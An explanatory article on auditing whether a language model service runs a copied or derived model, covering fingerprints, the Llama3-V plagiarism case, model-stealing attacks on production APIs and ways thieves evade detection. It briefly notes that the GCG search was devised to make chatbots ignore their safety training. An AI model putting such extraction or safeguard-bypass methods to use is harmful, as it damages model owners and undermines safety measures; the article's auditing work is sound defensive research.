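# Detecting copied or unlicensed language models from their behaviour

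## How language models are copied and what an outsider can observe

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars building the leading models behind chatbots and coding assistants, but the finished product is a set of files that costs almost nothing to copy. Someone with no right to a model can run it, alter it, rename it, or train a different model to imitate it. Owners rarely see this happen. They see only a website or paid service whose answers resemble their own model's.

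Researchers call the task of deciding what such a resemblance means "copyright auditing" or "ownership verification". The two broad approaches are to compare the behaviour of two models as they stand, or to plant a mark in a model before release and look for it later.

### Weights, tokens and probabilities

A language model's files hold its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) points out that weights do nothing without separate inference software to carry out the calculations they encode. Anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that software easily, so having the weights is, for practical purposes, the same as having the model.

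A model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, write the conversion as

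p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where z_i is the score of token i and τ is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. Suppose only three tokens are in play after "The capital of Australia is", with scores of 4 for Canberra, 2 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. At temperature 2 they flatten to 63%, 23% and 14%, and at temperature 0.5 Canberra takes 98%. The weights are the same throughout. One model can therefore give two different answers to one question, and a single differing answer is poor evidence that two services run different models.

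Operators also steer a model with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places before the user's text and that the user normally can't see. It might set a tone, forbid some subjects or supply a name. (A chatbot that introduces itself by some name may only be following its system prompt.)

Most customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive answers while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Models available only this way are closed-weight. If the developer publishes the weights for download, the model is open-weight, whatever its licence permits.

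### Altering a model, and imitating one

Three common operations derive new weights from existing ones. Fine-tuning continues the training on new material, such as legal documents or examples of good customer service. Quantization stores each weight less precisely to save memory. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calculates the memory needed by multiplying the number of weights by the bits each one takes up, often 32. A model with 7 billion 32-bit weights needs 28 gigabytes, and rounding the weights to 8 bits reduces that to 7. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging the corresponding weights.

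In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. This requires access only to the teacher's answers, not its weights, and it can take little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. Providers try to forbid distillation by contract. For example, OpenAI prohibits customers from using its API to create models that compete with its own, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024).

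### Four situations

The simplest case is theft, where someone takes the weights from a company's servers, or gets them from a leak, and sells access to the model. The service has nearly all of the original model's behaviour, though a new system prompt or some fine-tuning may disguise it.

An openly released model can't be stolen, but someone can break its licence or pass it off as their own work. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), cites a student group at Stanford that reportedly plagiarised the open model MiniCPM. The questions about Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor, also concerned the use of an open model under a new name. In such cases the suspect model's weights are derived from the original's, as they would be after a theft. But many legitimate models are derived from open models too, so showing that a service is built on one doesn't show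 that anyone broke a rule.

A student model trained on another model's answers inherits only some of that model's behaviour, because the training covers only the kinds of prompt the student's developer thought to send. Developers have accused competitors of running organised campaigns to collect answers for training students.

Finally, a provider can sell one model under another's name. Shao and colleagues describe a service that silently substitutes a cheaper model while charging premium rates. The substitute need not derive anything from the advertised model except its name. Because the customer has paid for the advertised model, a mismatch with it, rather than a match, is grounds for complaint.

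Real cases can combine these methods. A firm might download one company's open model, fine-tune it on answers from another company's closed model, and sell the result under its own brand. The resulting model's weights would come from the first company and part of its behaviour from the second.

### What counts as derived

Shao and colleagues formalise the central question as an ideal audit. The audit takes a suspect model M_s and a source model M_o, whose owner suspects copying, and returns 1 if M_s is derived from M_o and 0 otherwise. M_s is derived if it "inherits a substantial portion of its learned parameters" (weights) and, as a result, its behaviour from M_o. Following this definition, a derivative is a model made by altering the source model's own weights.

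The survey gives no numerical threshold for "substantial". This hardly matters for a fine-tuned or quantized copy, because every weight derives from a weight in the source model. It matters more for merged models. A blend of nine parts model A and one part model B descends from A on any reading of "substantial", but it descends from B only if the word is read loosely.

A developer can also start a student from random weights and train it on a million of the teacher's answers. The student's final weights result from the random start and the training, and none were copied from the teacher. The audit therefore has to return 0, however similar the two models' answers are, because the definition counts shared behaviour only when it results from shared weights.

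The survey somewhat loosely lists distillation among the techniques that alter a model's parameters, and its benchmark includes distilled models among the derivatives. Two methods that examine the weights directly separated those distilled models from unrelated ones essentially without error, which would be very surprising unless the distilled models carried the source's weights. Most likely they began as copies of the source and were then trained to imitate a different model, which would make them derivatives of the source but not of the model they imitated.

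Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, draw a similar boundary. They count fine-tuned, pruned and quantized versions as derived, and treat independently trained models as unrelated even when these share public training data, a similar architecture or similar test scores with the source. A student model trained from scratch on the source's answers does not fit clearly into either category. A test that flags such a student is wrong about derivation but may have correctly detected imitation. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the experimenters were trying to detect derivation or imitation.

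### Fingerprints, planted identifiers and text watermarks

A fingerprint is a distinguishing trait of a model that nobody put there on purpose. It might be a pattern in its weights or phrasing, or an unusual set of mistakes.

A planted identifier is something the owner trains into the model to recognise it later, typically a secret question with a prearranged answer. Many papers call this a model watermark. The owner has to add it before release, so it can't help with a model that was released without one.

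A text watermark marks the output instead. The software uses a secret key to steer the choice of words slightly, and anyone with the key can test a passage for the resulting statistical pattern. Wu and colleagues stress that tracing a text to its source in this way is different from determining whether a service runs a derivative of a particular model.

Papers use these words inconsistently. Shao and colleagues reserve "fingerprint" for natural traits and warn in a footnote that some papers use it for marks embedded by changing the weights. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) classify both secret trained-in responses and text watermarks as fingerprinting. They don't call their own method a fingerprint, although it uses a natural trait, because changing the weights destroys that trait. A paper with "fingerprint" in its title may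 therefore be about natural traits or embedded marks, and readers can tell which by checking whether anyone modified the model beforehand.

### Extract and verify

Shao and colleagues describe all fingerprinting using two functions. Extract(M_o) → F_o takes the source model M_o and produces its fingerprint F_o, a compressed record of something distinctive about the model. Verify(M_s, F_o) → 0 or 1 checks whether the suspect model M_s has a sufficiently similar fingerprint.

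In a hypothetical example, an owner finds 20 unusual questions to which the source model gives distinctive answers. The list of questions and answers is F_o. The owner puts the same questions to the suspect, which gives the recorded answer to 14 of them, for a score of 0.70. The owner then compares this score with those of reference models, which are models of known origin that show how much resemblance is ordinary. If a dozen unrelated models each match 2 to 5 answers, a threshold of 0.50 is well above their highest score of 0.25, and the suspect clearly exceeds it. If the unrelated models each match 13, the suspect's 14 matches are almost no evidence of copying.

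Other methods give both models the same set of ordinary prompts, without recording target answers. They turn the responses into numerical features, such as word frequencies, and measure the distance between the two sets of features. These methods also need a threshold.

In practice, every threshold produces some errors. Suppose the owner tries the test on 40 known derivatives and flags 34, then on 100 independent models and flags 3. The true-positive rate, the share of real copies that the test flags, is 85%. The false-positive rate, the share of independent models wrongly flagged, is 3%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it. To compare methods without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores above a randomly chosen independent model. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

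The information available to Verify depends on the examiner's access to the suspect model. With white-box access, the examiner can inspect the model's weights and internal states, as anyone can if the model is open-weight. With black-box access, the examiner can only send prompts and read the outputs.

The amount of information an examiner gets from each query varies. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) describes a range from text alone to the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and says that common APIs return probabilities for at most 20 tokens. Wu and colleagues assume the most restrictive case, in which the examiner sees only the final text and doesn't know the system prompt, the sampling settings or the training history. The owner still has the advantage of full access to the source model, and can prepare as much as time and money permit before first querying the suspect.

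### How much of a model leaks through its API

If an API returns numbers computed from a model's weights, a customer can try to work backwards to the weights. This has worked for one layer of some models.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the last step of a model's computation. In that step, the model multiplies an internal list of a few thousand numbers by a large matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives each token a score. A set of scores may have 100,000 entries, but because they are all computed from those few thousand numbers, after enough queries every new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of queries needed to reach that point gives the length of the internal list. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, it was about 2,048, which matches the list's true length. The attack also recovers the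 matrix from the collected scores, up to a linear transformation.

In this way they recovered the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered the exact size of the internal list and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. The final layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, it is a matrix with 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 131 million weights, which is just under 2% of the total.

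Later work hasn't recovered the rest. The linear transformation that Carlini and colleagues left undetermined can be narrowed in principle, but Finlayson and colleagues calculated in 2025 that the queries alone would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at gpt-4-turbo prices. They estimated that the computation for a model of that size would take thousands of years, though they advise treating this extrapolation with caution. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found that a provider that reveals the full ranking of the vocabulary from most to least likely token can leak an approximate final layer, even without giving out probabilities. Sufficiently short lists of the top tokens don't leak it.

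Ellis and colleagues worked under the tighter restrictions that most commercial providers now impose, using only response times and the probability of each token the model produced. They recovered rough dimensions but no weights. Across 32 open models, their estimates of the internal list's length were off by 23% on average. For models with more than 3 billion weights, their estimates of the number of layers and the total number of weights were off by roughly half. They typically used around 400 billion tokens per model.

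None of these attacks recovers weights beyond the final layer. A competitor with only API access can train a student model on the source model's answers, but can't copy the full model. If a suspect service runs the source's weights, they came from a theft, a leak or an open release.

An owner can use the same mathematics to check whether a file posted online contains a private model's leaked weights. Finlayson and colleagues show that a handful of token rankings from the official API is enough, because the final layer of any given model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orderings. However, very small changes to the weights defeat the check. After a single training step that moved no weight by more than about 0.0001, none of the full rankings they tested still passed, so a thief who does any fine-tuning escapes detection by this method. Detecting altered copies requires traits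 that survive the alteration, and an examiner who receives only text has to find those traits in the model's answers.

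## Distinctive answers: shared errors, private knowledge and purpose-built questions

When two models give the same answer, the match is evidence of copying only to the extent that it would be unlikely otherwise. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

LR = P(match | suspect derives from source) / P(match | suspect is independent)

A ratio of 1 means the match is equally likely whether or not the model was copied, so it provides no information about copying. A ratio of 40 multiplies the odds of copying by 40, so odds of 1 to 100 become 40 to 100.

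Correct answers have ratios close to 1 because developers train on much the same public text, so independent models agree on most well-known facts. If a derivative has a 99% chance of naming Australia's capital correctly and an independent model has a 97% chance, the ratio is 1.02. Even for fifty such matches, the product of the ratios is less than 3.

Mistakes are usually more informative than correct answers, because a question tends to have one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose the source model wrongly dates an obscure treaty to 1687. If a derivative repeats that date 80% of the time and independent models produce it 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 40. Two such errors, if independent of each other, give a combined ratio of 1,600.

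Shared errors point to copying only if independent models make different mistakes, and often they don't. Many models repeat the same popular misconceptions or give the same obvious answers. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024), in *TRAP*, asked several models for a random string of four digits. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B always answered 1234, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 1.3% of the time. The first three descend from Meta's original LLaMA, which may partly explain their agreement. An examiner who got 1234 from an unidentified service would have little idea which model was behind it.

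Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the matches are independent. A model with the wrong birth year for a politician will probably get the politician's age at death wrong too, so those two errors should count as roughly one.

Private knowledge can produce much larger ratios. If a model learned something from unpublished data, an independent developer had no way to teach it to another model, so the denominator is close to zero and even correct answers are strong evidence. But if the data leaked, or a supplier sold it to two companies, a match may have an innocent explanation.

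### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

In late May 2024 a three-person team, including two Stanford undergraduates, announced Llama3-V, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text). According to the technology news site TechNode, the team said it could train a model that surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4V for only $500. Within days, a user called pzc163 started a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face accusing the team of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. MiniCPM's developers investigated and posted their findings in the thread.

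MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, which carry a rare form of Chinese writing from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). Its developers had labelled the scanned images themselves and had not published them. They gave 1,000 images to several vision-language models built on Meta's Llama 3 and counted how often each pair of models produced exactly the same reading. Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 agreed on 87% of the images, while every other pair agreed on none.

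Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, with 182 in common. Those three numbers determine the rest:

| | MiniCPM right | MiniCPM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V right | 752 | 12 |
| Llama3-V wrong | 54 | 182 |

If the two models had erred independently, we would expect both to misread about 46 images (1,000 × 0.236 × 0.194). The actual number is four times as high.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because hard images are hard for every model. Suppose 200 of the images are so worn that any competent model gets 90% of them wrong, and nearly all the remaining errors are random ones on the other 800. Two separately trained models with the same error totals as these would then share about 163 errors. Wear on the bamboo could therefore explain most of the gap between 46 and 182.

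The other models in the test can't supply a better baseline. None of them ever agreed with MiniCPM, so none can have correctly read any of the 806 images that MiniCPM read correctly. A model that misreads every image would also misread the 194 that MiniCPM misread, but that wouldn't be evidence of copying.

It is more useful to compare the two models' wrong answers. The models agreed on about 870 images and were both right on 752, so they must have given the same wrong reading on about 118, roughly two-thirds of the images that both misread. An image's difficulty explains why both models misread it, but is a much weaker explanation for their giving the same wrong reading, although look-alike characters would account for some of these cases.

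The 752 correct readings are probably the best behavioural evidence, since nobody outside the MiniCPM team should have had the labelled images needed to teach a model this script. Both models were built on Llama 3, so they should resemble each other somewhat, but the results from the other Llama 3 models in the test show that this shared base doesn't give a model the skill. The MiniCPM developers also found that the two models made identical errors in a second unreleased feature, for operating web pages, which used a format the developers had only recently defined.

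The developers were the injured party and ran the tests themselves, but they uploaded the Llama3-V files so that others could repeat the tests. They did this because the Llama3-V team had taken down its page.

Matching answers couldn't show how the skill had passed from one model to the other, because someone could in principle have trained a separate model on MiniCPM's readings. The files suggested that the weights had been copied. Llama3-V's weights ran correctly in MiniCPM's code once the developers had renamed the parameters. The two projects' code differed only in formatting and variable names, and Llama3-V's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) contained special tokens that the MiniCPM team had newly defined. A version of MiniCPM with random noise added to its weights scored almost the same as Llama3-V on the bamboo images.

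TechNode reported that two of the three Llama3-V authors, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, apologised for a "failure to verify the originality" of the model and withdrew it. They said the third author had written the code.

### Making a question that singles out one model

Few owners happen to have an unreleased skill that would give a copy away. They can, however, construct questions to which their own model gives an answer that no other model would. Shao and colleagues call this targeted fingerprinting and write the matching score as

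V(M_s, F_o) = (1/n) Σ 1[Sim(M_s(q_i), r_i) ≥ μ]

where q_i is one of n questions, r_i is the answer recorded from the source model, and Sim measures how similar the suspect's answer is to r_i. The bracket counts 1 if the similarity reaches μ and 0 otherwise. The examiner flags the suspect if V, the share of questions that match, exceeds a second threshold, τ, based on the scores of reference models. For a four-digit number the first threshold is trivial, because the digits either match or don't.

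The five methods below all find their questions with some form of gradient-guided search. The best-known form is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which researchers devised in 2023 to make chatbots ignore their safety training. The search adds a string of arbitrary tokens to a prompt. It uses the model's weights to estimate which replacement tokens would make the desired answer more probable, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats, usually for hundreds of rounds. The resulting string tends to look like gibberish. The search requires the source model's weights but not the suspect's.

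### Forcing a preset answer: TRAP and ProFLingo

In TRAP, the owner picks a number at random, say 314, and writes a prompt that asks a model for a random string of three digits. The prompt ends with a suffix, optimised over 1,500 rounds, that makes the source model answer 314. The suffix should not steer other models, so they should give some other number.

Gubri and colleagues found that the search at first put the target into the suffix as digits, as "thirty-one", as Roman numerals or in French, so other models could copy the answer. Even with digits banned, one suffix containing "forty sevenones" and "XIII" led Guanaco-13B to answer 4713 consistently, although the search had used only Llama-2-7B-chat. The researchers therefore also banned 445 words associated with numbers. For four-digit targets on Llama-2-7B-chat, unfiltered suffixes had a false-positive rate of 3.8%. Banning digits reduced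 it to 1.35%, and banning the words as well reduced it to 0.13%.

In the main test, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the preset four-digit answer 95.2% of the time, while no other model gave it more than 0.2% of the time. A single match therefore has a likelihood ratio of nearly 500. Other models are less likely to give a longer number by chance, but it is also harder to make the target model produce one, and the true-positive rate fell to 76.8% with five digits.

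TRAP tests whether a service runs one exact model. A suffix that worked on a 7-billion-weight model never produced the target answer on the 13-billion-weight version from the same family. Some system prompt changes also defeated the test, and Wu and colleagues found that it often missed altered copies. A match is therefore strong evidence that the service runs that model, but a derivative may go undetected.

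Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*ProFLingo*, 2024) wanted questions that would still work after fine-tuning. They took 50 common-sense questions, such as where the sun rises, and chose a false answer to each, such as "north". For each question, they then searched for a 32-token prefix that made the source model give the false answer. They optimised each prefix under two prompt templates (the fixed text that a service wraps around a user's message) because they wouldn't know which template a suspect service used. They built the prefixes only from fragments of words and banned the target word, to avoid hinting at the answer.

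The matching score is the share of the 50 questions that produce the false answer. Eight models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B scored between 0.18 and 0.58, and eight unrelated models scored between 0 and 0.04. The unrelated models scored up to 0.16 with ordinary GCG prefixes, which lack the precautions against hints. For Mistral-7B-v0.1, the fine-tuned models scored between 0.14 and 0.32, and the unrelated ones again scored at most 0.04.

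Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B themselves, with aggressive settings. The score fell from 0.96 to 0.62 after 800 training examples, then declined more slowly. The lowest score over 240,000 examples was 0.24, still well above that of any unrelated model.

Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 0.70 on the questions made for v0.1, more than twice as high as any of the fine-tuned derivatives, although Jin and colleagues don't regard it as fine-tuned from v0.1. They attribute the match to similar data, structure and training, and argue that only the owner could train such a similar model. That argument is more reassuring when the companies in a dispute are unconnected than when they share a training recipe, or when a team has left one company and rebuilt its model at the other.

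### Recording answers to rare prompts: RoFL

Tsai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *RoFL*, reversed the procedure. They didn't choose an answer in advance. They fed the source model a very unlikely sequence of tokens, recorded whatever it answered, and then adjusted the prompt until the model gave that answer reliably. (A later version of the paper calls the method RAFP.)

The reasoning is that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds to text resembling the fine-tuning data. Hardly anyone fine-tunes a model on random fragments of Russian, Korean and French strung together, so its response to such a prompt should change little. The internet also contains no text from which two independent models would learn the same response.

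Rarity alone did not make the fingerprints reliable. When the search used only Llama 2 7B, the fingerprints failed completely on five of nine published derivatives. When it also used fine-tuned versions of the model, so that the prompt had to work on all of them at once, all nine derivatives gave at least some of the recorded answers, from 20% for Meditron, a medical model, to 100% for a Japanese model. Five unrelated models gave none. On derivatives that Tsai and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves, 93% to 100% of the fingerprints survived, so the published models were a harder test.

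### Close calls between two words: LLMPrint

TRAP, ProFLingo and RoFL all require the suspect model to reproduce a particular answer. LLMPrint, which Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, uses many more questions, each testing only which of two words the model is more likely to begin its reply with.

They start from the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and a pair of words from one category, such as "cat" and "dog". They then optimise a 20-token suffix to reduce two losses. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the source model's scores for the two words, the first loss is

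−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻|

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term rewards a higher score for the chosen word and the second penalises a large gap. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so in effect the search looks for near-ties. The idea is that a lopsided choice might be lopsided in every model, whereas the outcome of a close call depends on details peculiar to one. The second loss penalises suffixes that make words outside the pair too likely, since the comparison means little if the model would say something else anyway.

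Repeating this for 300 pairs produces a 300-bit string for the source model. The examiner gets the suspect's bits from its token probabilities. If the service returns only text, the examiner instead asks each question 100 times and counts the first words, which takes 30,000 queries. The matching score is the share of bits on which the two models agree.

Unrelated models will agree on many bits by chance, so Hu and colleagues run the test on 13 unrelated models to set a threshold. They take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores (a different σ from the one above) and set the threshold at τ = μ + 1.64σ. If the unrelated models averaged 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold would be about 0.616, and a suspect would have to match at least 185 of the 300 bits. If the scores were normally distributed, about 5% of unrelated models would exceed this threshold.

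The test of LLMPrint covered five source models and a pool of 463 post-trained and 233 quantized suspects. Post-training is further training after the main run, including fine-tuning. Using text alone, LLMPrint caught 87% to 96% of each source model's post-trained derivatives and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones, and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of the models derived from other sources. With access to token probabilities, it caught 88% to 97% of derivatives and wrongly flagged at most 0.6%.

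These are good results on an unusually large pool, but the error rate depends on the settings. When the experimenters asked each question 200 times instead of 100, the false-positive rate for Llama-3-8B rose to 9.3%, although one would normally expect more data to help. They attribute the rise to chance agreement. An examiner would have to fix the number of queries before looking at the suspect model.

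The derivatives that LLMPrint missed generally performed worse than the original models. The missed derivatives of Mistral-7B had dropped by about 20 percentage points on average on whichever of three standard benchmarks each had declined most. Hu and colleagues conclude that a copy goes undetected mainly when its maker has damaged it. That seems plausible, but the same figure for the detected copies would strengthen the argument.

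### Unlikely letters: Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting

Free-form answers are hard to compare, since "North" and "The sun rises in the north" mean the same thing. Wu and colleagues avoided this by allowing only the answers A, B, C and D. But unrelated models that know the subject will agree on the right letter, and a model that guesses will pick any given letter a quarter of the time.

Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting tests for copying with a multiple-choice answer that the source model would not normally give. The owner notes the source model's ordinary answer to a question, perhaps B, and picks the letter it is least likely to give, perhaps D. The owner then searches for a prefix that makes the model answer D. With that prefix, a derivative should also switch to D, while an independent model should answer as usual.

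To decide whether a question is good enough, they define the source-model counterfactual margin. If q is the probability that the source model gives the target letter, its log-odds are L = log(q / (1 − q)), which is 0 at 50% and positive above that. The margin is

Γ = min{L(with prefix), −L(without prefix)}

Suppose the source model answers D with probability 2% before the prefix and 95% after it. The two terms are 2.9 and 3.9, and the margin is the smaller of the two, 2.9. If the prefix had raised the probability of D only to 60%, the margin would be 0.4, however unlikely D was beforehand. The owner keeps a question only if its margin exceeds a chosen minimum.

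They also work out how large the margin Γ must be to guarantee that derivatives hit the target more often, on average, than independent models. This holds if 2Γ > ε_D + ε_I, where ε_D is the most that fine-tuning lowers the target's log-odds, and ε_I is the most by which the target's log-odds in an independent model with the prefix exceed those in the source model without it. In their measurements, limits of 2.97 for ε_D and 3.98 for ε_I each covered 90% of cases, so a margin above about 3.5 suffices. This means the prefix must raise the target's probability from below 3% to above 97%. Smaller margins can also work, while much larger ones can make unrelated models more likely to give the target too. The search therefore stops as soon as a question meets the required margin.

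To test a suspect, the owner asks 20 such questions and calculates the share answered with the target letter. An unclear reply counts as a miss. The owner should use results from unrelated models to set the threshold before the test.

| Source model | Source's own score | Mean score, derivatives | Mean score, independent models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
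| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 1.000 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.944 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 1.000 |

The average AUC is 0.986, against 0.888 for ProFLingo on the same source models. (The mean scores come from a separate diagnostic set of suspects, so they don't correspond exactly to the AUCs.)

An AUC of 1 means only that every derivative outscored every independent model in that row. It doesn't supply a threshold, and scores differ enough between rows that an owner would have to calibrate one separately for each source model. Mistral's derivatives, for example, average 0.43, not far above the 0.31 that independent models average on the questions made for Qwen3-1.7B Base. Each source was also tested against only eight to eleven independent models. A test that wrongly flagged one independent model in twenty would still have a better than even chance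 of flagging none in a pool of that size.

Wu and colleagues also trained a Llama-2-7B student on 2,472 answers from Mistral-7B. Their detection figure for the student rose from 0.31 before training to 0.88 afterwards, even though none of its weights came from Mistral. The training used multiple-choice questions much like those in the test, which may have made the student easier to detect.

### Can the thief spot the questions?

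A service that runs a stolen model could refuse to answer gibberish. The usual tool is a perplexity filter, which uses a language model to measure how improbable a prompt is and rejects anything above a limit. Tsai and colleagues set the limit so that 95% of ordinary prompts would pass, and the filter rejected all of their original fingerprints. They then made the search favour more natural prompts. Rejections fell to 20%, but the share of fingerprints that worked also fell, from 100% to 90% on the source model and to 80% on a fine-tuned copy.

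LLMPrint did better against a more lenient filter, set to pass 99.9% of questions from a standard exam benchmark. About 81% of its prompts got through, and those identified 92% of Llama-3-8B's post-trained derivatives from text alone. Wu and colleagues made their prompts less conspicuous by breaking the prefix into four or eight pieces and scattering them through the question.

Filtering also makes the thief's service worse. The stricter limit would reject one ordinary prompt in twenty, which paying customers would notice. The lenient one would reject about one in a thousand, which most thieves could probably accept.

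A thief who learns the questions can also train the model to stop giving the telltale answers. When Wu and colleagues leaked half of their questions to a simulated attacker, fine-tuning eventually removed all the target answers to those questions. It was much less effective on the questions the attacker hadn't seen; with the prefix broken into eight pieces, the model still gave at least 80% of the target answers to them. An owner should therefore assume that a question is no longer reliable once the suspect has received it. Tsai and colleagues suggest investigating with newly made questions and keeping others secret to use as proof. The owner would publish cryptographic hashes of the secret questions before releasing the model. A hash is a short code computed from a text that doesn't reveal the text. Anyone who is later shown the questions can check them against the published hashes and confirm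 that they existed before the dispute.

### Is the search practical?

Making the questions is slow. Jin and colleagues needed about an hour and a half per ProFLingo question on a single graphics processor, or roughly three days for all 50. On Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, Wu and colleagues measured about 20 minutes per question for their own method, 26 minutes for ProFLingo and over two hours for TRAP. The owner only has to make the questions once, and doing so takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a leading model. But the largest source model in any of the five papers has 13 billion weights. The search runs the model many times per round, so it would need considerably more computing for the much larger models that companies most want to protect.

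For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, the search might not converge at all, because the question must still produce the forced answer after those steps. Jin and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with two models trained to reason step by step, and had to add an instruction to answer directly.

The search sometimes works on such models. Hu and colleagues used LLMPrint to fingerprint DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and caught 96% of its post-trained derivatives and 89% of the quantized ones from text alone. LLMPrint needs only the first token of the reply, which the reasoning that follows can't change. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a preset number or a false answer would survive several pages of reasoning. The examiner must also be able to see the first token, and a service that hides its model's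 reasoning doesn't show it.

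## Statistical comparison of ordinary outputs

An examiner can also give two models ordinary prompts, such as requests to continue a paragraph or complete some code, and compare large numbers of answers statistically. No single answer has to be distinctive, and the prompts look like normal customer traffic.

Some of these comparisons test whether two services run exactly the same model, while others test whether one model descends from another. Researchers sometimes use the same tools for both, but the same result can mean opposite things depending on the test's purpose.

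### Identity and descent

A test of identity starts by assuming that two models have the same distribution of answers to every prompt. A test of descent starts by assuming that the suspect is independent of the source. Both can produce a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the starting assumption is true. A small p-value in a test of identity is evidence that the models differ, while in a test of descent it is evidence that they are related.

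| Suspect model | Behaves identically to the source? | Descends from the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered copy | Yes | Yes |
| Unaltered copy with a hidden system prompt | No | Yes |
| Quantized copy | No, but it may be very close | Yes |
| Fine-tuned copy | No | Yes |
| Independent model | No | No |

Quantized copies are the hard case because they descend from the original but are no longer the same model, since their probabilities differ slightly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied an identity test with a false-alarm rate of about 5% to quantized copies of Llama-3.1 8B. The test distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original in every trial, but an 8-bit copy in only 8% of trials. A thief's 4-bit copy would therefore fail the identity test even though it is stolen. If a provider rounded the weights to 8 bits, theelevated risk would be that the model usually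 passes although customers aren't getting exactly what they paid for.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes fingerprinting and identity testing as having opposite aims. A fingerprint should survive fine-tuning and changes in deployment, whereas an identity test should detect them.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues' test compares two samples of answers. In their main experiments, each sample had about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, cut off at 50 tokens. One sample comes from a trusted copy of the model, with answer distribution P, and the other from the service, with distribution Q. The test estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them:

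MMD(P, Q) = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)]

Here z and z′ are random answers from P, w and w′ are random answers from Q, E is the average, and k is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two answers are. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The MMD is positive if answers resemble others from their own model more than they resemble the other model's.

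The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy answers one prompt with "the old king" and "the old queen", and the service answers it with "an old king" and "an old man". The two trusted answers match in two positions, as do the two service answers. The four pairs with one answer from each source match in 2, 1, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1.25. Up to a scaling factor, the estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

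To find out whether 1.5 is large, the examiner can use a permutation test. If both samples came from the same model, the labels "trusted" and "service" would be arbitrary, so the examiner shuffles them and recalculates the MMD. There are only three ways to divide these four answers into two pairs. The real division gives 1.5, and the other two give 0 and −1.5. (Estimates from small samples can be negative.) The real division gives the highest value, but there is a one-in-three chance of that if the models are the same, so the p-value is 1/3. With 250 answers on each side, the examiner would shuffle the labels at random perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the shuffles gave an MMD at least as large as the real one, the p-value would be 0.012.

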